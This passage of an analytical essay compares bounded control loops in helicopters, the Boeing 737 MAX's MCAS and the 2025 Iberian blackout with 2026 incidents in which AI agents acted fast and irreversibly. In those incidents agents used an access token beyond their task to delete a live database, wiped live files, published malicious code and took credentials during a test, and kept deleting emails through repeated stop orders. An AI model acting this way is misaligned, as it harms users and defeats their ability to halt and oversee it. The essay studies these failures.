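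The outer loop is the autopilot, which holds attitude, airspeed and heading through trim actuators. According to *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*, these actuators have 100% authority but can move no faster than 10% of the range per second. They also move the pilot's stick, whereas the fast actuators change the pitch of the rotor blades without moving the stick. The pilot can override both loops by using the controls normally.

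Suppose that a fault makes one of these loops push as hard as it can in one direction. If the loop has authority $A$ and a top speed $r$, then after a time $T$ it has moved the control by at most

$$d(T) = \min(A,\ rT).$$

After a fault, the fast loop reaches its 10% limit almost at once and goes no further, even if nobody notices. The slow loop's trim actuators move the control by 10% after one second and 30% after three, and push it against its stop within ten seconds. The slow loop's limit only gives the pilot time to respond, so the pilot has to notice the fault and act before the control reaches its stop.

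What happens to the helicopter itself depends on physics. In a simple model of rolling, the roll rate $p$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{p}{\tau} + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is the control offset as a share of full range. The constant $\alpha$ is the acceleration that full control would produce, and it is smaller for a heavier aircraft. The time constant $\tau$ describes damping, the resistance of the rotor to being tilted. Take round figures for illustration, with $\alpha$ = 120 degrees per second squared and $\tau$ = 0.5 seconds. If the pilot does nothing, the helicopter banks as follows.

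| Faulty loop | Bank after 1 second | Bank after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with 10% authority | 3° | 15° |
| Full authority, moving at 10% per second | 1° | 19° |
| Fast, with full authority | 34° | 150° |

No helicopter in the Navy's manual has the combination in the last row, because a fault would turn the aircraft upside down by the time a pilot with a three-second reaction time responded. The other two faults do similar amounts of harm in that time, although one actuator has ten times the authority of the other.

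Damping matters nearly as much as the limits. Without it, the 10% fault would bank the helicopter 54 degrees in three seconds, rather than 15 degrees. Even with damping, the bank passes 50 degrees within ten seconds and keeps growing, because a held control produces a steady roll rate. The authority limit therefore bounds how far the loop can move the controls and leaves the pilot most of the range to oppose it, but the aircraft's attitude stays bounded only if someone or another loop acts.

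The two loops also depend on each other. A steady crosswind or a change of speed requires a lasting change in control position. If the fast actuators supplied it, they would stay near their limits, with little travel left to counter the next gust. The slow loop takes over the lasting change, much as secondary control on the grid frees the primary reserve.

The EH101, a European helicopter, uses the same pairing. *An Evaluation of a Simple PID Controller Designed Using Optimal Control Theory*, by Fenton, Rawnsley and colleagues, describes fast actuators with limited authority, which suppress disturbances, and slow actuators with full authority, which retrim the aircraft. The fast actuators respond to the present deviation and how quickly it is changing, so their command returns to zero once the helicopter is steady on target. A third control term, which adds up past deviations and holds the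 total, goes mainly to the slow actuators.

It took a great deal of engineering to make sure that the EH101's authority limit held when parts failed. Fenton and colleagues report that the control laws use only 15% of the processors' capacity. Much of the rest goes to detecting failures, inside the system and outside it, so that the computers can stop using a bad sensor. Each flight computer contains two makes of processor, and two teams in different places wrote the software, which makes it less likely that one mistake disables everything.

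### Repetition: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A limit on each action does not limit the total effect if the action can happen again before anyone has undone the last one. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it up.

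The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. (The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it is harsh on Boeing, but it relies on Boeing's own emails and design documents for the facts given here.) In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

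Either number is an authority limit like the helicopter's, but it applied to each activation, and the design did not limit the number of activations. *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019) describes the sequence. It is testimony to a Senate committee by the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel. If they did, and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after their correction.

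In cycle $k$, let the pilots take back $p_k$ degrees of the 2.5 that MCAS can add. If MCAS uses its full authority each time, the stabiliser's error after $n$ cycles is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2.5 - p_k).$$

Suppose the pilots recover 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time. The stabiliser stays where the last command left it, so the error grows by half a degree per cycle and reaches 5 degrees after ten, unless the stabiliser hits a mechanical stop first. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, recovering the same four fifths would have left an error of 1.2 degrees after ten cycles.

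On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, a faulty sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so, an average of at least once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each activation, but only partly countered the last few. MCAS was designed to return the stabiliser to its original position once the measured angle of attack fell below the threshold, but that measurement came from the same sensor, so MCAS would not reverse its action while the sensor was stuck high.

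People at Boeing had noticed that MCAS could activate repeatedly before the aircraft went into service. In June 2016, according to the House Committee, a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a review meeting later that month, participants also discussed a false sensor reading. They concluded that MCAS was small compared with the other systems that would react to the fault, so no redesign was needed. Boeing told the committee that its experts had considered repeated activation and expected crews to manage it with well-understood techniques.

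So only the crew limited the total, and that limit was only as good as Boeing's estimate of how quickly a crew would respond. Boeing assumed four seconds, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated that finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but did not pass it to the FAA. The recorded first activations lasted nine or ten seconds. If each covered the whole 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser was moving at about a quarter of a degree per second, so it would have moved one degree before a pilot who took four seconds reacted, and the full 2.5 degrees before one who took ten.

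The four-second assumption had weak support. An international review panel found no studies supporting the FAA's figures for pilot recognition and reaction times. When Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the other effects of a bad angle-of-attack reading. In the accidents, the control column was also shaking and the pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". After it raised MCAS's limit to 2.5 degrees, pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator and the classification stayed the same.

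The three flights compared in Sumwalt's testimony show that a trained crew cannot always be relied on to limit what a fast system does. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. After several MCAS activations, the captain used two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew landed safely with manual trim. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the crew also appears to have used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The recordings suggest that the switches were later back on. Two short corrections followed, and five seconds after them MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time. Only one of the three crews found the right action soon enough, though three flights are far too few to estimate the odds.

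Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with better limits for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee, that version could move the stabiliser only once per activation, had less power to push the nose down, took readings from at least two sensors, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Each difference would have helped on the MAX, but only the limit of one movement per activation deals directly with repetition. After the crashes, Boeing changed the MAX so that MCAS uses two sensors instead of one, and Sumwalt mentions a software update with further layers of protection.

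### Spread: the Iberian blackout

A failure like that of MCAS, where one device acted many times, can also come from many devices that each act once, if each action makes the next more likely. This happened to the electricity grid of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The whole system went down within about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage.

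Unlike the grid's frequency, its voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where there is too much reactive power. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, and generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a fixed proportion of the electricity they produced. If a plant cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage around it rose.

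About half an hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France had dealt with power swings across the continent by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures worked, but they lowered the load on the lines and raised the voltage, which was still within its operating range. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the voltage began to climb at 12:32. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller wind and solar units dropped another 208. Rooftop solar systems also began to switch off before the larger disconnections started.

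| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
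| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete | |

These disconnections and the smaller losses before them removed more than 2.5 gigawatts in roughly 78 seconds. The figure for 12:33:17 may be too low. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report, says that the drop in frequency indicated a loss of more than 1,100 megawatts, and that investigators did not then know why most of those plants had disconnected.

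None of these events was large for a country of Spain's size. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The generation lost at the Granada transformer equalled 1.4% of that, and the biggest wave less than 4%. Portugal lost another 5,900 megawatts. The generation lost in the first 78 seconds was about a twelfth of the demand that the two countries had lost ten seconds later.

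A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that every megawatt of generation that disconnects raises the voltage enough to disconnect another $k$ megawatts. An initial loss $L$ then grows to

$$L\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{L}{1-k}, \qquad k < 1.$$

Starting from 355 megawatts, the total disconnected is 710 megawatts if $k$ is 0.5 and 3,550 if $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade ends only when nothing is left to disconnect. Requiring $k$ to be below 1 is a crude version of the small-gain condition, which requires the effects travelling round a loop to be weak. The real $k$ varied from place to place and second to second, but each of the three waves was bigger than the one before, which is consistent with a value above 1.

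People had set most of the things that determined $k$. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules allowed up to 435, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most five kilovolts below the level at which plants could disconnect. Some plants disconnected even earlier. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, and that some plants disconnected instantly on a voltage measured at the wrong point. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already recommended a review of these settings in its report. It had an interest in blaming the generators, but ENTSO-E's panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. The panel found other faults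 too, including conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

The slower layer could not step in, because Spain's operators connect shunt reactors by hand and had no time to do it. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. The operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the power swings made the voltage too low. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. The panel also recommends automating the switching, which would mean more fast action without approval.

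The grid's automatic defences worked as designed, but they protect against falling frequency, and the cascade spread through high voltage. Continental Europe sizes its primary reserve, which responds to frequency, to cover a loss of 3 gigawatts, more than the 2.5 gigawatts lost first. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain* describes the next defence, automatic disconnection of consumers, starting as the frequency fell towards 48 hertz. By then generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and disconnecting consumers does not lower it.

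The physical limits did little to help either. The panel's simulations suggest that even with more inertia, Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. Inertia limits how fast frequency can change, but it gave no protection against the fast change in voltage.

The voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report on the April 2025 blackout, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts such an episode as a voltage violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, so this one did not count, although it helped bring down two national grids.

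Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 15.5 hours after the collapse. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, so engineers had to restore power to them from neighbouring areas. Restoration took several hundred times as long as the collapse, and it could not undo the disruption to people who had spent the day without trains, traffic lights and telephones.

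### Fast actions that are large on purpose

Most of the disconnections in Spain were protective trips, which engineers use to put equipment quickly into a state they have chosen as safe. These actions are large by design. A household circuit breaker cuts off a whole circuit in a fraction of a second when the current is dangerously high. A nuclear reactor's protection system can drive its control rods into the core within seconds, stopping the chain reaction. The shutdown removes perhaps a thousand megawatts from the grid, and the reactor may not restart for hours or days. Nobody approves either action at the time, and neither is a small correction that soon undoes itself.

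A trip has only one possible end state, which engineers can study for years before the equipment runs, whereas a generator's fast control loop can end up anywhere in its permitted range. Engineers can also be confident that the trip will not repeat, because a breaker that is already open cannot open again. The maximum number of actions $N$ in the previous section's formula for harm is therefore one.

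The state a plant shuts down into has to stay safe for long enough. A reactor still produces several per cent of its full heat after the chain reaction stops, and it needs cooling for days or more. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but they later melted because the tsunami had knocked out the power for their cooling. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe off state, which is one reason helicopter designers limit the automatic system's authority and let the pilot override it.

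A protective system must also work when the ordinary controller has failed, so engineers usually give it its own sensors and its own logic. Independence also reduces mistakes. Suppose that a sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm in a year. A system that trips on one sensor has a 1% chance of tripping for nothing, but if it has three independent sensors and trips only when two agree, the chance is

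$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. The same arithmetic applies to a sensor that fails to detect a real danger. MCAS, by contrast, relied on one sensor at a time. The House Committee quotes FAA guidance that no catastrophic failure should result from the failure of a single component, and notes that Boeing had not rated the hazard as serious enough to need a second sensor.

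Engineers accept false alarms because they can estimate what each one costs. Let a trip cost $C$, and let it prevent a loss $H$ if the danger is real, which it is with probability $p$. Tripping is worthwhile when

$$pH > C.$$

A 1,000-megawatt reactor idle for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth €1.2 million at €50 each. If the accident it might prevent would cost €10 billion, shutting down is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 8,000 is real. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for shutdown and let the system act without waiting for an operator, since the delay would cost more than many needless shutdowns.

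On 28 April, this inequality justified disconnecting for the owners of the Spanish plants, if they counted only their own costs. Disconnecting 355 megawatts for four hours costs about €71,000 at the same price, a small sum to protect expensive equipment. But $C$ left out the cost to everyone else. On a quiet day, with plenty of reactive power in reserve, a trip would hardly have affected the rest of the grid. That afternoon, each trip pushed the next plant closer to its own threshold, so the cost to the system depended on how many other plants were about to disconnect, which no single owner could know. A state that is safe for a machine can be dangerous for the larger system, which is why Finland plans for the sudden loss of its largest reactor.

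One trip in the same event probably did limit the damage. When Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the continent, protective devices cut the lines to France. This made the collapse of the Iberian grid certain, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports that the European system had no significant disturbance beyond a small area of south-west France. Engineers had decided beforehand that the devices should disconnect the whole peninsula to protect the rest of the system.

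### What remains of the first premise

The first premise was that fast loops in engineered plants make small, local and reversible corrections. That is a fair description of a helicopter's stabilisation system or a generator's response to frequency. It is wrong about protective trips, and it was wrong about MCAS and the Spanish generators, although in both cases engineers had reasons to think each single action manageable. A version that survives these cases would read:

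*Fast automatic actions in engineered plants have bounded consequences where designers have set a limit, and where that limit still holds when the action repeats and when other devices act at the same time. The limit may be on the size of a correction, or it may come from a destination that engineers have analysed in advance.*

This is weaker, and whoever claims that the limit exists must show that it does. For the helicopter's fast loop, the claim is easy to check, because the actuator cannot travel beyond its share of the range however often the software commands it. For MCAS, the claim depended on how quickly pilots would react in a noisy cockpit. For the Spanish grid, it depended on the settings of thousands of devices, many of which the operators could not see.

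The blackout also bears on the third premise and its rival, that nobody approves fast actions simply because there is no time. The disconnections in Spain happened as quickly as the corrections that hold the frequency steady every day, so there was no time to approve them either. If lack of time were enough to justify leaving an action unattended, it would have justified the disconnections too. The panel would still let plants act within a fraction of a second, but it recommends higher and better-checked thresholds, and generators that respond to the voltage itself, so that one plant's trip is less likely to cause the next.

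## What one fast action by an AI agent can do

The fourth premise is that an AI agent's fast actions need not be small, local or reversible. One clear case is enough to establish this, and several occurred in 2026, involving databases, software, money and email. Most accounts of them come from the people who caused or suffered the damage, so some of the facts have only one person as their source.

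### One call that deleted a database

PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote on X that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live production database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. That volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

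In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion request. Railway's API accepted the request, as it would from any script with a valid token, and deleted the volume at once. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

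PocketOS's agent needed access to only one test environment, but its token let it access and delete anything in the account. Railway also issues tokens that work for only one project, though Abdelwahab concedes that the company did not make the choice obvious. In control terms, the token set the agent's authority. The designers of a naval helicopter gave its fast loop authority over only a tenth of the controls' range because small corrections need no more.

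The two companies disagree about the backups. Crane writes, in a post copied on Readwise, that Railway stores a volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies off-site in case of disaster. The length of the outage is also unclear. Computing reports 30 hours, but Crane wrote only that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion and the data were still missing. Railway recovered the data after about two days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

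The nine-second figure, the instructions Crane had given the agent, and the agent's explanation all come from Crane's account. He asked for the explanation afterwards, and in it the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. This is weak evidence of what caused the call, because a model writes such an explanation from the text of the conversation.

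The deletion was a single jump, so the second section's formula for harm reduces to $c + R$, the repairable harm plus the irreparable harm, and fast detection doesn't help. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the damage was already complete. PocketOS worked from three-month-old data until the recovery, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. If Railway restored everything, $R$ was close to zero and almost all the harm was repairable.

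### 48,000 files in under two minutes

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a case from later in 2026, based entirely on one Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly, and the last involved replacing an old test copy of his folders.

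That test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent deleted the old copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed the live files too. It deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds. The developer had wanted to delete about 7,300 of them, and the other 48,218 were live.

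The agent was therefore deleting live files at a rate $r$ of roughly 470 a second. At that rate, the developer would still have lost about 4,700 files if he had stopped the deletion after 10 seconds. To keep the loss below 100, he would have had to stop it in about a fifth of a second, roughly the time a person needs to press a button after seeing a light.

The deletion also destroyed the store in which Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, kept its copies. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the contents. While the store was intact, the developer could have restored any recorded file with a short command, so the loss of that file belonged in $c$. Once the store was gone, the loss of every recorded file already deleted moved into $R$. One deletion in a long series can therefore make all the earlier ones irreversible.

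An approval gate might not have helped. The developer could have seen a request to clear out an old test folder, as he had asked, with no mention of the junctions. He would have needed to know more about his folders than the agent did, just when he had most reason to think the job was routine.

### Code that runs on other people's machines

Deleting files on one computer harms mainly their owner, but publishing software can affect anyone who installs it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, six reached real targets. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment had left the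 connection open.

In one of these incidents, a model called Mythos 5 published a package with hidden malicious code to a public registry, where programmers download ready-made components. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to reach more of the company's systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

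Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Anthropic, judging its own products, thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. But it also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

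The registry's automatic security systems removed the package, much as a protective trip disconnects a faulty machine. This limited further victims but did not give the security company its credentials back. The attack was not local by the second section's test, because it affected 15 outside systems before the registry removed the package. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until 24 July. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

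Software can cause this kind of damage, and far more of it, without an AI agent. CrowdStrike, a security company, sends frequent updates to the protective software on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it released one that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If it affected them at an even rate, that is about 109,000 devices a minute, so withdrawing the update after five minutes would still have left more than half a million affected.

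CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. According to its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, some kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the correction, so they needed a workaround. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of connected Windows machines running its software passed 97% of the pre-update number on 24 July. It reached about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation, on 29 July, ten days after the update.

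CrowdStrike had a slow layer and a fast layer for updates, and the error came through the fast one. The company tests new versions of its program by hand and by machine, then releases them in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small configuration files that help the program recognise new threats. Because these have to arrive quickly, they went to customers after an automatic check, without a staged release. The check had a bug and passed a faulty file. CrowdStrike points out that these files are not code. They looked like the small corrections a fast loop can make without approval, yet one of them could crash the whole computer. The company later promised to release these files gradually too.

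A mistaken update spreads as far as the software's distribution carries it, whoever publishes it, so an AI agent with permission to publish a package or an update has the same reach as a person. The difference is in what the publisher knows. CrowdStrike's engineers could be wrong about a file, but they knew they were sending it to real customers, and an agent may not know that.

### A gift of 52 million tokens

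Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026. He gave it a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and its own account on X. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that strangers then created a currency named after the agent and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began giving small amounts of the currency to people who asked for help.

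One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed a small sum for treatment. The agent tried to send him tokens worth about $300 but sent its entire holding of more than 50 million tokens. SolanaFloor says they were worth about $441,000 at the time. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts their value at roughly $250,000 and says the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended.

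Neither valuation is a good measure of the loss. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. Pash's agent would have had the same problem if it had tried to sell. Even $40,000 is about 130 times the intended gift. Public transaction records show the transfer and the quick sale, but the explanation of the cause comes from Pash.

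According to Pash, the agent's session had crashed and he restarted it. The agent kept its long-term notes but lost the recent conversation, so it no longer knew that it already owned a large number of tokens. It bought a small amount for the gift and checked its balance, which correctly showed 52 million tokens. It mistook them for the new purchase and sent them all.

Whether the sender of a mistaken payment can get the money back depends on the payment system. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the bank may return the money. An instant bank transfer, which in the euro area has to reach the recipient within ten seconds, is harder to reverse. If the payer has entered the wrong amount, their bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient normally has to agree. On a blockchain such as Solana, where this transfer took place, there is usually no bank to ask. Once the network has confirmed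 a transfer, only someone who controls the receiving wallet can send the tokens back. The issuers of some currencies can freeze a holder's balance, but that does not undo the transfer.

In all of these systems, the sender's chance of recovering the money falls with time, because the recipient may spend it. In Lobstar Wilde's case, that chance lasted fifteen minutes at most and depended on a stranger's goodwill. The same rules would have applied if the agent had sent $300 by mistake, but hardly anyone would have minded. The amount therefore matters as much as the finality of the transfer, and the agent could send a thousand times too much as quickly as the right sum.

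### An inbox and three orders to stop

In the same month, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software Pash had used to build his. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting messages in bulk.

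Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes its screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included a note that it would keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

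In the formula, $T_d$ was short because Yue was watching, but $T_s$, the time needed to stop the agent, was at least two minutes. Her orders went into the same conversation as the task, so they were just more text for the model to process. Stopping the program at the computer worked because it did not depend on how the model interpreted a message. A helicopter pilot can likewise push against the autopilot without relying on it to accept a command.

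Yue says her real inbox was too big. An AI model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it compacts, or shortens, a long conversation. During compaction, her agent lost the instruction to wait for her approval. Pash's agent similarly lost its record of the tokens it owned. These agents kept the person's limits in the same text that the software shortened or discarded, whereas a power plant's control system doesn't lose the target for a generator's output because it has recorded too many measurements.

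Most of the emails were probably recoverable, because the commands in the screenshot moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days.

### The cases on the five properties

The table scores each agent's action on the properties from the second section.

| Action | Size | Growth | Persistence | Reach | Undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting PocketOS's volume | A whole live database | None in the data, but more bookings to reconstruct each hour | Until Railway restored the data | One company and its customers | Only the hosting company could do it |
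| Clearing the test folder | 48,218 live files | None after the deletion ended | Permanent without another copy | One developer | No, once Git's store was gone |
| Publishing the package | One small package | Stolen credentials opened more systems | About an hour for the package, longer for the credentials | 15 outside systems | Removal stopped new installations only |
| Sending the tokens | The agent's whole holding of one currency | None | Permanent | One recipient and those who bought from him | Only the recipient could do it |
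| Deleting Yue's emails | Reportedly hundreds of messages | None after the agent stopped | Until she restored them | One person | Probably, from the trash |

The database deletion was not small, the package's effects were not local, and nobody on the sender's side could reverse the transfer. These cases show that a fast action by an AI agent need not be small, local or reversible. None of these effects would have faded on its own.

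How long an action takes is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Yue's agent worked for several minutes and probably did the least lasting damage, while a nine-second call left a company without its data for two days. The model that published the package did so after a long series of steps, in which it first had to find an email provider that would let it register an account. Anyone reading along could have stopped it during that time, but nobody was monitoring the run.

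### How often agents take irreversible actions

Five cases in about half a year are weak evidence of how often such losses happen, because journalists pick the dramatic ones and smaller losses may never get beyond a support forum. For example, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that he asked the company's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted his database and the disk with the data. He later marked the matter as solved, and no reply in the thread confirms or corrects his account.

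The best available figures come from Anthropic's study of how people use its agents. Its researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface for developers. They had Claude read each call with the surrounding text and rate its risk and the agent's autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Claude also judged whether a person was involved, whether there were safeguards such as restricted permissions, and whether the action was reversible. The results were as follows:

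- 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. Most of them were presumably intended, since even a correct email to a customer is irreversible. The 0.8% is the share of calls where a mistake would be permanent, not an error rate.

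The 0.8% figure may also leave out some of the most dangerous calls. Claude judged each call from roughly the same text the agent had acted on. PocketOS's agent apparently thought it was deleting a staging volume, and Claude Code thought it was clearing out a test folder. A judge with the same information could easily make the same mistake and count both deletions as recoverable. If so, the figure mainly covers actions that look irreversible beforehand, such as sending an email, and omits those that look recoverable but aren't.

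The study's other limits could make its estimates too high or too low. When Anthropic's researchers checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and a long series of file edits counts for more than a short task with one important step. The sample covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

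The scores also hide the worst individual calls, because Anthropic grouped similar calls and gave each group a mean score. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit got 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. That risk score is reasonable for a typical trade, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent sends a thousand times too much.

### What 0.8% means over a long task

An agent may make a hundred calls or more in one task. If each had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one in 100 calls would be

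$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

The chance of at least one such action would be about 8% over ten calls and about 98% over 500 calls, so an action that is rare in any single call can still be likely to happen during a long task.

However, calls are not independent. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that looks for a bug may only read files. Suppose 8% of calls are irreversible in one task out of ten, and none are in the other nine. The average is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of the 100-call tasks contain an irreversible call. Differences between tasks always lower this share, because the irreversible calls are concentrated in fewer tasks.

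Irreversible calls can also be spread across many tasks, because many tasks consist of long preparation followed by one final step, such as sending a report or publishing a new version. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and no task had more than one, 80% of 100-call tasks would contain one. If every call in certain tasks were irreversible, only 0.8% of tasks would be affected. Anthropic could not determine where in this range the true share lies from the 0.8% alone, and it had no reliable way to link customers' separate calls into tasks.

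A task with a single irreversible step at the end is easier to supervise than you might expect from the 55% figure, because a person can review the result once, just before it goes out. Unexpected irreversible steps are harder to handle. Neither PocketOS nor the developer who lost his files had any reason to expect one where it came.

### Are newer models more careful?

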